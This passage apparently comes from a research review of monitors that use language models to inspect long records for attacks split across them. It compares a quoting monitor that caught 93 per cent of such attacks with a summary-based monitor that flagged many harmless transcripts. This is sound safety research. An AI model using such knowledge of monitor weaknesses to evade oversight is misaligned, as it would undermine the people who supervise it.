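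Several systems described earlier combine designs, though researchers tested them mostly on shorter records or different tasks. Ben-Levi and colleagues gave a pair of models hints from a program, and Sun and colleagues paired a program that arranges the record with a model that judges it. The Gemini study paired a probe with a language model, and *LongRCA Bench* paired summaries with the original text.

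How one model passes evidence to another can determine whether the combination works. In one of Pramod and colleagues' set-ups, a model quotes suspicious passages from the record and a second call scores the quotations. It caught 93 per cent of the split-up attacks and raised its first alarm at the right time in 50 per cent, the best result for timing. In another set-up, one model reads the untrusted text and passes a summary to a second model, which gives the verdict. This second monitor gave the maximum suspicion score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 10 per cent. A follow-up check attributed most of these scores to the summary, which had primed the second model to expect harm.
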